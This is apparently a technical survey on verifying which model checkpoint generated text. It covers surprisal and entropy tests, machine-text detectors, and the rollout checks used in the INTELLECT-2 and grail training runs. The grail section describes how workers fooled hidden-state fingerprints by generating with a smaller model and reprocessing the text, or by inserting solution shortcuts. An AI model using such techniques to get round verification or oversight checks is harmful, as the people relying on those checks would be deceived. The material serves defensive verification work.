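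Memorized text has a surprisal below the model's entropy. Mudireddy and colleagues scored excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* under Llama 3.1 8B, and the surprisal of both was several standard errors below the entropy. The model was nearly certain of each next word in the *Alice* excerpt, with an average entropy of 0.11 bits (about 0.08 nats) per token. Sampling from the model would almost never reproduce such a passage, since even with a 99% chance of matching each token, the sample would diverge after about 100 tokens.

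A two-sided test, which rejects excesses far from zero in either direction, correctly rules out the model as the author of these excerpts. A one-sided test, such as Mudireddy and colleagues' cutoff of three standard errors above the entropy, attributes them to the model. But text that the model wrote at a low temperature also has a surprisal below the entropy, so a verifier who uses the two-sided test without first estimating the temperature would wrongly conclude that the model didn't write it.

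Boilerplate, such as a standard license notice or a list of imports, causes a milder problem, because its predictable tokens carry almost no evidence about the author. If only 50 of a solution's 500 tokens involve any real choice, and the illustrative values of 0.8 and 0.3 apply to those 50, external text would lie 2.7 standard errors from zero instead of 8.4. The verifier can identify such samples in advance, because the standard deviations from the forward pass show how much evidence a sample could contain. It could then label them undecided.

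### Testing the whole collection

A verifier with 10,000 solutions may care more about how many the model wrote than about whether it wrote any particular one. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, treat this as distribution testing, which studies how to tell from samples whether two probability distributions are close. Their tool, Anubis, tests whether a given model wrote most of a set of code samples or only a few.

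Anubis first draws as many fresh samples from the model as there are in the suspect set. It computes the probability of every sample in both sets and sorts the samples into buckets within which probabilities differ by at most a factor of two. If the two sets fill the buckets in clearly different proportions, Anubis reports that few of the suspect samples came from the model. If the proportions match, a second test compares how often each individual sample in a bucket appears in the two sets.

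The first step uses more information than an average. A set made half of memorized solutions and half of very surprising ones could have an average excess of zero, but its solutions would fall into the wrong buckets.

Canonne and colleagues also have to account for strings that can be split into tokens in more than one way, such as "a!=b" in GPT-2. A string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its splits, so Anubis searches for alternative splits over short stretches of text. The verifier can avoid this problem for rollouts if the transcript contains the original tokens. But a prover who passes off rollouts as licensed text may have converted them to plain text and back, which can change the split.

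Canonne and colleagues tested Anubis on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, with 2,000 samples per problem from each of three code models. They replaced a varying share of one model's samples with those of a target model, then measured how well Anubis separated sets in which the target generated at least 90% of the samples from sets in which it generated at most 30%. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random set of the first kind above a random set of the second, was above 0.9. DetectGPT, an earlier detector, did considerably worse. Accuracy fell with smaller sets, but they report about 80% reliability with 1,000 samples.

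These results transfer only partly to the inspector's case. If the model wrote 3,000 of the 10,000 solutions, the whole collection would belong to the group that Anubis treats as mostly external. Each test set also contained hundreds or thousands of answers to a single problem, whereas licensed solutions probably cover thousands of problems with a few answers each. Long solutions almost never repeat word for word, and a sample that appears only once in the two sets combined adds exactly zero to the formula for the test inside the buckets, so that test would contribute nothing.

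The verifier could still compare proportions by having the checkpoint write a fresh solution to each of the 10,000 problems, then comparing the two distributions of excess surprisal, each measured in standard errors. A surplus of samples near zero, on top of a spread-out external distribution, would suggest a mixture of model-generated and external data. Nobody appears to have tried this. It would take more compute than scoring and require the original prompts or good substitutes.

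### Comparing two possible authors

If the verifier knew both the model's probabilities and the external author's, it could use a test with no blind spot. It would add up log(*p*/*q*) over all the tokens, where *p* is a token's probability under the model and *q* is its probability under the external author. This sum is the log-likelihood ratio. When both sources are fully known, no other test has a lower missed-detection rate at the same false-alarm rate.

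The author uses "the" and "your" equally often, while the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. "The" therefore scores log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, and "your" scores log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. The average score per token is 0.193 if the model wrote the text and −0.223 if the author did. The absolute values of these averages are the two KL divergences between the model and the author. The averages have opposite signs whenever the sources differ, even for the publisher who always writes "numbers".

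In *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) use this benchmark to show how well any test can do. For a fixed false-alarm rate, the missed-detection rate of the best test falls roughly as exp(−*n* × *D*), where *n* is the number of tokens and *D* is the KL divergence of the external source from the model. The formula assumes independent tokens, but a similar result holds for some kinds of dependent text. They conclude that the better a model predicts human writing, the harder it is to tell the two apart.

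In practice the verifier has *p* but not *q*. If it suspects that the solutions came from another company's open model, it can load that model and score the text under both. Radvand and colleagues tried this with four open models and assigned each text to the model that gave it the lowest average surprisal. False positives never exceeded 2%. The test missed at most 4% of texts in six of eight cases, but it missed 10% to 14% of those that Llama 3 wrote. The researchers attribute these misses to Llama 3's similarity to Llama 2, another of the candidates.

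For human authors, the verifier could build a substitute for *q*, for example by fine-tuning a copy of the preceding checkpoint on solutions that are certainly external, holding some out to measure error rates. If the model wrote a sample, the expected log-likelihood ratio is positive as long as the copy differs from the original checkpoint. If the publisher wrote it, the expected ratio is negative only if the copy predicts the publisher's text better than the original does, which the verifier can check on the held-out solutions. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on checkpoints from a real training run.

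*Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) uses a ratio that needs no fine-tuning. The method takes a reference text from each of two known sources and reduces all the texts to sequences of a limited number of symbols. It then fits simple models, in which each symbol depends only on the one before, to test whether the test text fits better when pooled with the first reference or with the second. An inspector would use fresh samples from the checkpoint as one reference and solutions known to be external as the other. These simple models ignore most of what a language model captures about a text, so the method would probably supplement scoring rather than replace it.

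All of these methods need data of known origin. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, point out that AdaDetectGPT and its predecessor don't control how often they flag human text. They trained a classifier that does control this rate, using human writing from 18 datasets in eight fields, all from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They trained on equal amounts from each field because detectors did poorly in fields that were underrepresented in the training data.

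Solutions published before 2022 may well be in the model's pretraining data, and memorized text scores differently from text the model has never seen. This is a problem for the verifier but not for an ordinary detector. The verifier can reduce it by searching the transcript for the reference solutions and dropping any it finds. Alternatively, it could commission new solutions from programmers who work under supervision without AI tools, but it might only be able to afford a few hundred.

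No reference data can separate authors who are nearly the same. Radvand and colleagues show that, for text made of independent tokens, the two error rates of any test add up to at least

½ × exp(−*n* × *D*)

If the solutions came from a closely related model, with a divergence of 0.002 nats per token, any test's false positive and false negative rates on a 500-token solution would add up to at least 18%. But if a single source wrote all 10,000 solutions, the verifier could pool their five million tokens and easily detect even that small a divergence.

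## Detectors of machine-written text: Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars

Much of what researchers have measured about surprisal and entropy comes from detectors, programs that try to tell machine-written essays, articles and stories from human ones. By 2023 their designers had developed almost the same score as the basic test, but they used it to check whether any machine had written a text, while the verifier needs to know whether one particular model did.

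### Comparing a text with altered copies

The simplest detectors compute a text's average surprisal under some language model and flag the text if the value is low. The reasoning is that a model generates words that are likely given its training data, while people use some unlikely words because they are trying to express a particular thought.

In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured how well average surprisal detects machine-written text when the detector has the model that wrote it, known as the white-box setting. Five open models, with 1.5 to 20 billion weights, continued the first 30 tokens of news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and Reddit stories at a temperature of 1. On the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, average surprisal scored 0.95 on stories, 0.83 on news and 0.82 on Wikipedia text. The Wikipedia score fell from 0.91 for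 the smallest model to 0.71 for the largest. Results were still uneven in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), a comparison of detectors on 12 open models, where surprisal alone scored 0.62 on news text by the first 13-billion-weight Llama model and 0.99 on news text by Llama 3.

DetectGPT, the method that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself. A second model called T5, which fills in blanks, replaces about 15% of the words, two at a time, and repeats this to make 100 copies. The score is

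*d* = log *p*(text) − average of log *p*(copy)

divided by the standard deviation of the copies' log-probabilities. If the model wrote the text, most changes swap a phrase it favored for one it favors less, so the probability drops. Changes to human writing can raise the probability or lower it. With the source model, DetectGPT scored 0.97 on news, 0.92 on Wikipedia text and 0.97 on stories.

DetectGPT needs about a hundred scoring passes per text and relies on T5 to suggest sensible replacement words. In a coding solution, these replacements would often break the program, which would make the altered copies less likely whether a person or a model wrote the original.

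### Fast-DetectGPT and excess surprisal

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, dropped the copies. At each position, the model's own predictions already list every alternative token with its probability, so one forward pass is enough to compare the token that occurred with the ones that could have. They call their score the conditional probability curvature:

*d* = (log *p*(text) − *μ*) / *σ*

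Here *μ* is the log-probability one would expect if the model chose a fresh token at every position while the preceding text stayed as it is, and *σ* is the standard deviation of that log-probability. Their first version estimated both from 10,000 random draws, but they also give exact formulas. For position *j*,

*μ*ⱼ = sum over *x* of *p*(*x*) × log *p*(*x*)

*σ*ⱼ² = sum over *x* of *p*(*x*) × (log *p*(*x*))² − *μ*ⱼ²

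Adding the *μ*ⱼ over all positions gives *μ*, and adding the *σ*ⱼ² gives *σ*².

This is the basic test with its sign reversed. The log-probability of the text is minus its total surprisal, and *μ* is minus its total entropy. For a text of *n* tokens, then,

*d* = −(*n* × excess surprisal) / *σ*

and since *σ*/*n* is the standard error of the average surprisal, *d* is the number of standard errors by which the excess falls below zero. "Sort the numbers first." has a score of +0.05, and changing "numbers" to "values" lowers it to −1.06.

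Bao and colleagues point out that the numerator is the sum of two older detectors, average log-probability and entropy. They had not expected the combination to do so well, since entropy alone was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50. The next table gives their averages over news, Wikipedia text and stories for the open models. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, which they ran at a temperature of 0.8, biomedical answers replace the Wikipedia text.

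| Who wrote the machine text | Model used for scoring | Average surprisal | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | The model that wrote it | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| The same five | GPT-Neo, for all texts | not reported | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-Neo | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-Neo | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

GPT-Neo, one of the five models in the first row, is an open model with 2.7 billion weights. When it stood in for the source model, Fast-DetectGPT drew the alternative tokens from another open model, GPT-J. Fast-DetectGPT scored one batch of news texts in 4 minutes, while DetectGPT took 22 hours.

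Most of Fast-DetectGPT's improvement over DetectGPT came from the numerator. In one set of ChatGPT news texts, the log-probabilities of single tokens had a standard deviation of 2.19, which fell to 1.63 after correcting for entropy. Dividing by *σ* improved accuracy only slightly, but it matters more to a verifier because it puts samples of different lengths and subjects on one scale.

A threshold borrowed from Fast-DetectGPT can mislead a test for a model's own samples. Bao and colleagues report that machine-written texts typically score about 3 and human ones about 0. But a model's own samples at a temperature of 1 should average 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, as Zhou and colleagues also note in their 2026 paper on error guarantees. A text that scores 3 is more predictable than the scoring model's own samples. The model that wrote it may have sampled at a low temperature or excluded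 unlikely tokens, or it may be a chat model whose text was scored by a model without the same tuning. Bao and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning pushed ChatGPT toward likely tokens, which would explain why they detected its text more accurately than GPT-3's (0.96 against 0.87).

If a verifier flagged only scores above 1.5, halfway between the two typical values, it would miss about 93% of the text the checkpoint wrote at a temperature of 1. The verifier should instead look for scores close to zero, whether positive or negative.

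### Binoculars and the astrophysicist capybara

Fast-DetectGPT computes its probabilities from the text alone, because the prompt is rarely available. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) illustrates the problem this causes with a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given the request, but without it, "capybara" and "astrophysicist" in the same sentence look very unlikely, so a detector that relies on surprisal labels the text as human-written.

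Binoculars uses two closely related models to estimate how surprising a machine's text would be in such an odd context:

*B* = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

The numerator is the text's average surprisal under the first model. The denominator is the average surprisal, also under the first model, of the tokens that the second model would choose at each position. Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, as the first and Falcon-7B, the model it was tuned from, as the second. They classify text as machine-written if *B* is below 0.901. In the capybara example, GPT-4's answer had a perplexity well above the average for both human and machine text, but its *B* was 0.73.

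If both models are the same, the denominator is the entropy, and *B* is 1 when the excess surprisal is zero. A checkpoint's own samples at a temperature of 1 would therefore be classified as human at the 0.901 threshold. If the models differ, the denominator is the second model's entropy plus its KL divergence from the first, and the added divergence lowers *B*.

Binoculars detected over 90% of the news articles, stories and student essays written by ChatGPT while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000. This is a much stricter measure than AUROC, which can be high even when a detector catches little machine-written text at low false positive rates. If the same rate held for licensed solutions, Binoculars would wrongly flag about one in 10,000. But Hans and colleagues didn't test source code, and the other detector experiments described here covered only prose.

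The ratio works poorly for code. Suppose the model is 99% sure of every token in a 100-token snippet and gives one alternative the remaining 1%. Its entropy is 0.056 nats per token, and it would write one unlikely token per snippet on average. With two unlikely tokens, the ratio is 1.82, higher than the 1.35 that Hans and colleagues found for strings of random tokens. With none, it is 0.18, which looks like an extremely confident detection. Yet the model's own snippets would contain no unlikely tokens 37% of the time and at least two 26% of the time. The difference between the loss and the entropy, measured in standard errors as in Fast-DetectGPT, is only about one standard error from zero for both snippets. A verifier should therefore prefer the difference to the ratio.

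Hans and colleagues also found that Binoculars classified three of 11 famous texts as machine-written, including the US Constitution, which scored 0.76. They consider this consistent with what Binoculars measures, which is whether a similar language model could have generated the text. A purchased dataset that quotes well-known material would trigger the same false positives.

### What the prompt is worth

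The verifier can avoid the capybara problem by putting the prompt before the sample and averaging the scores of only the sample's tokens. In *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024) did this with news summaries written by Llama 2 7B Chat, another open model, and compared them with 200 human texts from the same news collection.

| Detector | AUROC without the prompt | AUROC with the prompt |
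|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | 0.474 | 0.998 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.819 | 0.958 |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.999 |

The gains probably won't carry over in full. Only the machine texts got a prompt, which included the article to summarize, so names and phrases taken from the article became highly predictable. The detectors may have picked up little more than the presence of an article before the text. They also scored the summaries with models other than Llama 2. The verifier should put a prompt in front of every sample, including the known external ones it uses to measure false alarms.

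The benefit also depends on the prover handing over the real prompts. If the 10,000 solutions arrive without them, text may look improbable only because its prompt is missing, as in the capybara example, even though the verifier has the right weights. The verifier can also make a Binoculars-style comparison with the pretrained checkpoint from which fine-tuning began, which the training transcript should contain.

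### How the detectors do on current models

The scores in these papers come from models of 2019 to 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) tested the detectors on five recent open chat models with 7 to 119 billion weights, including OLMo 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. The models wrote from instructions, such as to continue an article for about 150 words, sampling each token from the 50 most likely at a temperature of 1. The detectors did not see the instructions. The researchers scored the texts first with the small Qwen3.5-2B and then with the source models themselves, leaving out the largest because it had no base version to serve as a partner.

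| Detector | AUROC without the source model | AUROC with the source model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Average surprisal | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Binoculars | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Without the source model, both detectors did worse than the plain measures they were meant to replace, in large part because of text written in response to instructions. On text by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.72 when the model continued a passage and 0.52 when it followed an instruction. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to cross-entropy, the baseline that the detectors compare with surprisal. On most datasets, instructions left the surprisal of the machine text about the same but made the two scoring models less uncertain, or more alike in their predictions, which lowered the cross-entropy toward the surprisal.

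The choice of scoring model also mattered a lot. On the same OLMo text, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.83 with the old Falcon models and 0.23 with the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4. At 0.23, the detector rated the human text as more machine-like than the OLMo text in about three out of four pairs.

Wang and colleagues' own detector measures how much a text's entropy varies from token to token, relative to its average. They argue that people spread information evenly, while models concentrate their uncertainty at a few decision points. It scored 0.87 without the source model, the best of the detectors they tried, but only 0.73 with the source model, so a verifier that has the weights has little reason to use it.

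The 0.90 for Binoculars is the closest measurement to the case of a verifier who lacks the prompts, since it used the right weights and a base version as partner. But Binoculars' scores varied a lot, with 0.95 on Gemma 4's text, 0.78 on Qwen3.5's, and 0.67 on biomedical answers of about 33 tokens. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.91 or more on OLMo's text but 0.47 on Gemma 4's.

We can't predict from these figures how the basic test would do on current models when the prompts are available. Even when Wang and colleagues used the source model, they took Fast-DetectGPT's baseline from the base version instead of the model that wrote the text, so the score was no longer the excess surprisal. If the verifier uses the source model's weights for both the surprisal and the baseline, and has the right prompt, the model's own samples at a temperature of 1 will score close to zero by construction, whether the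 model dates from 2019 or 2026. Text from other sources may score differently under newer models, but nobody seems to have measured this for current models with the prompts included.

### Text from other models

A detector should flag text from any model, but a verifier that did so would wrongly accuse an honest prover who bought machine-written data. Most of the evidence suggests this would happen often. In a test on news text, Bao and colleagues used GPT-Neo in place of the source model. It separated its own text from human writing with an AUROC of 0.997. The AUROC was 0.97 for text from GPT-2, 0.94 for OPT, a model from Meta, and 0.90 for GPT-NeoX, a larger model from GPT-Neo's developer. It dropped to around 0.7 for the first two generations of Llama, which Bao and colleagues attribute to differences in training data. Mitchell and colleagues tried all nine pairings of three models as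 writer and scorer, and DetectGPT did best when the two were the same.

Stronger scoring models detect text from even more sources. *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) ran Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-3.5, reconstructing GPT-3.5's full predictions from the few top probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned. The detector scored 0.98 on text by ChatGPT (a version of the same model), 0.97 on text by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and 0.92 on text by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

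These comparisons, all with human writing, show that text from other models tends to fall on the machine side of human text, but not that it scores the same as the scoring model's own. GPT-3.5 might give Claude's text a score of 5 and its own samples a score of 0, and a two-sided test that checks for scores near zero would then correctly clear Claude's text. But a verifier can't count on such a gap. Human text usually scores below zero and text from a more predictable model can score above it, so text from models in between may land near zero. External machine text therefore seems more likely than human writing to fall into the basic test's blind spot.

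Closely related models are the hardest to tell apart. When Radvand and colleagues compared four possible authors, their method confused Llama 3 and Llama 2 but never missed text from the much larger Qwen model. Results were similar for news and Wikipedia text, so they conclude that family resemblance mattered more than subject or size. *FAID* (2025) compared 500 scientific abstracts from each of three Gemini versions and found nearly identical rates of common words and phrases. It recommends treating a whole model family as one author. But phrase counts ignore most of what a model's probabilities capture, so a verifier with the weights might still separate versions with nearly identical counts.

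None of these experiments used a checkpoint of a new model to score text from the same developer's earlier release, which may be the most awkward case in practice. The publisher's programmers may well have drafted their solutions with the prover's previous chatbot. Those solutions would still count as external, but they would probably resemble the new checkpoint's output more than any competitor's text does.

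The "guaranteed error rates" in recent detectors don't apply to identifying which model wrote a text. Zhou and colleagues let the user choose how often their classifier may flag human writing, with a default of 5%. They define the alternative to human authorship as a mixture of many language models, so flagging text from any of them counts as a correct detection. A verifier could use such a classifier to check a claim that people wrote certain solutions, but not to identify which model wrote the others.

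Much external data is now partly machine-written. Zhou and colleagues cite estimates that language models processed the abstracts of at least 13.5% of the biomedical papers indexed in PubMed in 2024, and that at least 15.8% of the reviews for a leading machine-learning conference that year were AI-assisted. The share may well be higher among coding solutions. Suppose the prover's model wrote none of the 10,000 solutions, but the publisher's staff drafted 4,000 of them with a competitor's model. If the test flags 1% of human solutions and 60% of the competitor's, the verifier sees about 2,460 flags. With the error rates assumed earlier, it would see about 2,770 if the prover's model had written 3,000 solutions and people had written the rest. Because these totals are so close, the verifier can't use them to tell an honest prover from a dishonest one unless it knows the 60% figure.

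The verifier can estimate that figure by having several open models answer the same problems and scoring their answers under the preceding checkpoint. It can't do this for models it can't access, but it can ask the publisher which tools its staff used. If the publisher names an open model, the verifier can use the log-likelihood ratio instead. Bao and colleagues also suggest identifying a text's source by comparing its Fast-DetectGPT scores under several candidate models, but they did not test this.

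## Live reinforcement learning runs that check who generated the samples: INTELLECT-2 and grail

Some reinforcement-learning projects pay strangers to generate rollouts with a particular checkpoint, then check that they used it. Unlike the users of most detectors, the checker knows exactly which model should have written the text, and has its weights, the prompt and the exact tokens. That is about as much information as the verifier of a training transcript could hope for. Two of these projects, INTELLECT-2 and grail, have published their checks, which they used on people who could earn money by cheating.

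*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of further training for QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on mathematics and coding problems. Volunteers around the world generated the rollouts on their own machines. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a similar but smaller run, which trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems. In about 320 updates, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 3% to 41%.

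### Workers, validators and trainers

Both systems have three roles. A worker downloads a recent checkpoint, attempts its assigned problems and uploads the rollouts. A validator checks a random selection of those rollouts. The trainer, which runs on the project's own computers, updates the model and publishes the new weights.

Generating rollouts takes most of the computation, about 4.5 times as much as training in INTELLECT-2. Workers could save money by running a smaller model, rounding the weights more coarsely, stopping long answers early or picking easy problems. The incentive to do this can be strong. In grail, a worker's score grows with the fourth power of its share of the rollouts, so doubling its share multiplies its score by sixteen. A single graphics processor running the standard software produced about 128 rollouts per six-minute round, while the most productive worker submitted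 more than 7,000.

A validator runs the submitted tokens through the expected weights and checks whether the results fit. It can't regenerate the answer and compare the two, because the model samples its tokens at random and would write something different the second time. The check takes a single forward pass, which Jaghouar and colleagues say is up to 100 times faster than generation. In their run with shorter answers, the first rollouts arrived about ten minutes after workers received new weights, and validators usually finished their checks within a minute.

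The validator also controls the prompts. INTELLECT-2 uses the worker's address, the training round and the number of earlier submissions to compute which problems the worker must attempt, so the worker can't pick easy ones. Neither project describes fixing the random numbers used to sample each token, which would allow a much stricter test.

### Fingerprints of the hidden states

INTELLECT-2's main check is TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed for customers who want to know whether a company is really running the model they pay for. Before a language model predicts a token, its last layer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. Every 32 tokens, the worker takes the 128 entries with the largest magnitudes, because rounding errors affect those least, and encodes their positions and values as the coefficients of a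 polynomial. The resulting fingerprint takes up 258 bytes.

The validator recomputes the hidden states from the submitted text and compares them with the fingerprint. The match doesn't have to be exact, because different processors and software give slightly different results. Computers store each number as a scale (the exponent) and a set of digits. TOPLOC accepts a fingerprint if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the remaining digits are close enough. When the text was generated honestly on different hardware and software, at most 28 exponents differed. When another model generated it, at least 125 differed. When a hidden instruction told the model to praise tacos in every answer, at least 67 differed.

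These margins are wide enough that Ong and colleagues had no false positives or false negatives. However, they point out that a slight update to the weights would be much harder to detect than a different model. They also describe how a worker can get around the check by generating the text with a small model, running the finished text once through the correct model, and submitting the hidden states from that run. The fingerprint will be valid because the correct model processed those tokens, even though it didn't choose them.

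### INTELLECT-2's checks on token probabilities

Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also check the probabilities the expected model gives to the tokens in the rollout. Under their simplest rule, a rollout must either reach the maximum length or finish with the special token that ends an answer, and in the second case the expected model must have given that token a probability above 0.1. Otherwise a worker could append the token wherever it wanted to stop.

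This rule will reject some honest rollouts. Suppose an answer passes ten points where the model gives the end token a probability of 0.01. An honest worker will stop at one of them about 10% of the time, and the validator will reject the rollout. Jaghouar and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Their other rule uses the whole rollout. When a model samples from its own predictions, most of the tokens it chooses have high probabilities, so a chart of those probabilities has one peak near 1 and falls toward 0. If a smaller model chose the tokens, some will be very unlikely under the expected model, and the validator checks for the second peak they create near 0.

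A model's own text also contains some unlikely tokens. If the tokens with probabilities below 0.01 have a combined probability of 3% at some position, the model will choose one of them there 3% of the time. A validator could add up these combined probabilities over a rollout and compare the total with the number of unlikely tokens in it. That would correct for hard and easy passages in much the same way as subtracting entropy from surprisal. As described, INTELLECT-2's check uses only the probabilities of the chosen tokens.

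### What grail added

Grail uses its own fingerprint, based on the same principle as TOPLOC. The validator picks 16 positions in a rollout and, at each one, compares a four-byte number computed from the 32 largest entries of the hidden state. A worker who guessed would have at most a 0.16% chance of passing at one position and almost no chance of passing at all 16.

Workers in the early deployment got around the fingerprint. Some generated text with a smaller model and used the correct one only to process it afterward, as Ong and colleagues had warned. Others changed the first few tokens of an answer to insert a shortcut or the solution. The correct model then processed the altered text, and the answers became very short because it no longer needed to reason through the problem. Templar Research concludes that a hidden-state proof shows which model processed the tokens but not which model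 sampled them, which is what the trainer needs to know.

Grail also requires workers to report the log-probability of every token they chose, which the validator compares with its own values. This catches a worker who ran the wrong weights throughout. It probably doesn't catch one who ran the correct model over the finished text, since that also yields the correct log-probabilities.

The team therefore looked for statistics that would distinguish honest from manipulated probability traces, the sequences of probabilities that the expected model gives to a rollout's tokens. They tried skewness (how lopsided the distribution is), kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) and a coefficient that measures whether it has two peaks, but most of these were too noisy or changed too much with the prompt and the model. The 10th percentile (the value that a tenth of the probabilities fall below) worked consistently,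 as did the median in harder cases.

The model gave the tokens of "Sort the numbers first." probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9. The median is 0.5, and the 10th percentile, interpolated between the two lowest values, is 0.28. Replacing "numbers" with "values" lowers the third probability from 0.4 to 0.1. The 10th percentile then drops to 0.14, but the median stays at 0.5.

Counting peaks can fail because the shape of the distribution depends on the model. Templar Research saw two peaks with large model families but a single peak near zero with smaller models. Low probabilities were unusually common in both cases, so checking the 10th percentile detected both. INTELLECT-2's test might miss the single-peak case if it strictly requires two peaks.

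Grail computes its statistics over the whole rollout and again over its opening. Suppose a worker replaces the first 20 tokens of a 500-token answer with tokens that are very unlikely under the model. They make up only 4% of the answer, so the 10th percentile of token probability over the whole answer becomes roughly the 6th percentile of the untouched part, which may not look suspicious. But they make up two thirds of the first 30 tokens, so both the 10th percentile and the median there fall close to zero.

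Templar Research found almost no false alarms with the fingerprint check, so a worker who fails it is banned for about two hours. A low 10th percentile can also come from ordinary variation, so a worker is banned for it only if a significant fraction of the worker's sampled rollouts fail in the same round.

To see why this helps, suppose 5% of honest rollouts fail and 60% of rollouts from a smaller model fail. Suppose also that the validator samples 20 rollouts and bans a worker if six or more fail. If failures are independent, the validator will ban an honest worker about once in 3,000 rounds and catch a worker who always cheats more than 99% of the time. But failures may not be independent, since an honest worker's rollouts might all fail together if a whole batch of problems has an unusual format.

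Templar Research doesn't publish error rates for these checks, and says it hasn't yet ruled out some attacks on them. The practical evidence for them is that the run continued and the model learned about as well as in a conventional run with the same settings. This shows that cheating didn't ruin the training, but not how much went undetected.

### How old the weights are

A worker generates rollouts while the trainer is still updating the model, so the weights have changed by the time the trainer uses those rollouts. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policy lag, the age of the weights that generated a rollout, from policy drift, how far the model's predictions have changed since then.

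Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, lets its training software use rollouts up to two rounds old by default because sending new weights over the internet takes time. In INTELLECT-2, sending 62 GB of weights to all the workers took 14 minutes on average. Each round contained eight updates, so the lag could reach 16 updates. The rollouts in grail were up to eight updates old, and Hu and colleagues trained at lags of about four and eight updates.

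Different tokens in the same rollout can have different lags. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) splits the lag into the part that builds up while the model is writing the rollout and the part that builds up while the finished rollout waits. Suppose a worker writes half of a rollout with the weights from update 100 and half with those from update 102, and the trainer uses it at update 106. The average lag is five updates, one from writing and four from waiting. Long rollouts tend to have larger lags because they take longer to write.

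Developers also have reason to keep the lag short because a long one can slow learning. Li and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion weights learned more slowly at first when they allowed lags of up to eight updates. Jaghouar and colleagues saw no harm from lags of up to four rounds in a smaller model, but still chose two for the main run. Ordinary reinforcement-learning rollouts are therefore likely to come from weights only a few updates old.

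### How fast the match fades

The best measurements of drift come from *RollVerify*. The system it describes pauses unfinished rollouts at every update and rescores them under the new weights. A token's shift is how far the ratio of its new probability to its old one is from 1, so a token that goes from 0.40 to 0.41 has a shift of 0.025. Without filtering, the average shift was between 0.016 and 0.025, depending on the model.

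This shift can be converted into excess surprisal. For text sampled from the old weights, the expected shift at a position is the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities of all possible tokens. An average shift of 0.02 therefore means that about 1% of the probability has moved between tokens. If all of it moved between tokens with surprisals of 0.5 and 3.5 nats, the excess surprisal would change by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 nats. That is a tenth of the 0.3 nats assumed earlier for external text, and less than the standard error of 0.036 for a 500-token solution. Some of the movement will also cancel out, so a lag of a few updates should hardly affect the test.

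Very small changes can affect nearly every rollout, though. Hu and colleagues once rejected any rollout whose token probabilities had changed by a geometric average factor outside the range 0.999 to 1.001, which discarded up to 99% of the data. The logarithm of that factor is the change in average surprisal per token, so up to 99% of rollouts had moved by more than about 0.001 nats. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), the documentation for a widely used training library, lists the same bounds as typical.

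Some of this difference is unrelated to lag. Li notes that the programs that generate text and train the model can give different probabilities from the same weights, because they use different numerical precision or software. Jaghouar and colleagues found the probabilities from their generating program too unstable to use and recomputed them on the training computers. A verifier should therefore expect a small mismatch even with the right checkpoint.

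The system in *RollVerify* cuts off a rollout at the first segment whose average shift reaches a limit. With an 8-billion-parameter model, stricter limits left much less text.

| Limit on the average shift | Share of unfinished tokens kept |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 91% |
| 0.015 | 80% |
| 0.012 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 67% |
| 0.005 | 20% |

These figures come from separate training runs, in which the models developed differently, but they suggest that most of the text had shifted by between 0.005 and 0.02 when the system checked it. A rollout's age predicted the shift poorly. When the researchers instead discarded rollouts older than one, two or three updates, the average shift was 0.017, 0.018 and 0.018, respectively. The shift also grew during training. After about 400 updates, so many tokens failed the checks that it became more efficient to go back to generating every rollout from the current weights.

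Scoring is cheap enough to do continuously. Computing the shifts took 20 seconds of a 310-second training step.

### When the saved checkpoints are far apart

The checkpoints in a training transcript may be much further apart than those these systems use. If the prover saved one every 1,000 updates, as Choi and colleagues did with GPT-2, the whole grail run would fit between two checkpoints. The verifier would then have to use a model that solves 3% of its problems to score rollouts from one that solves 41%.

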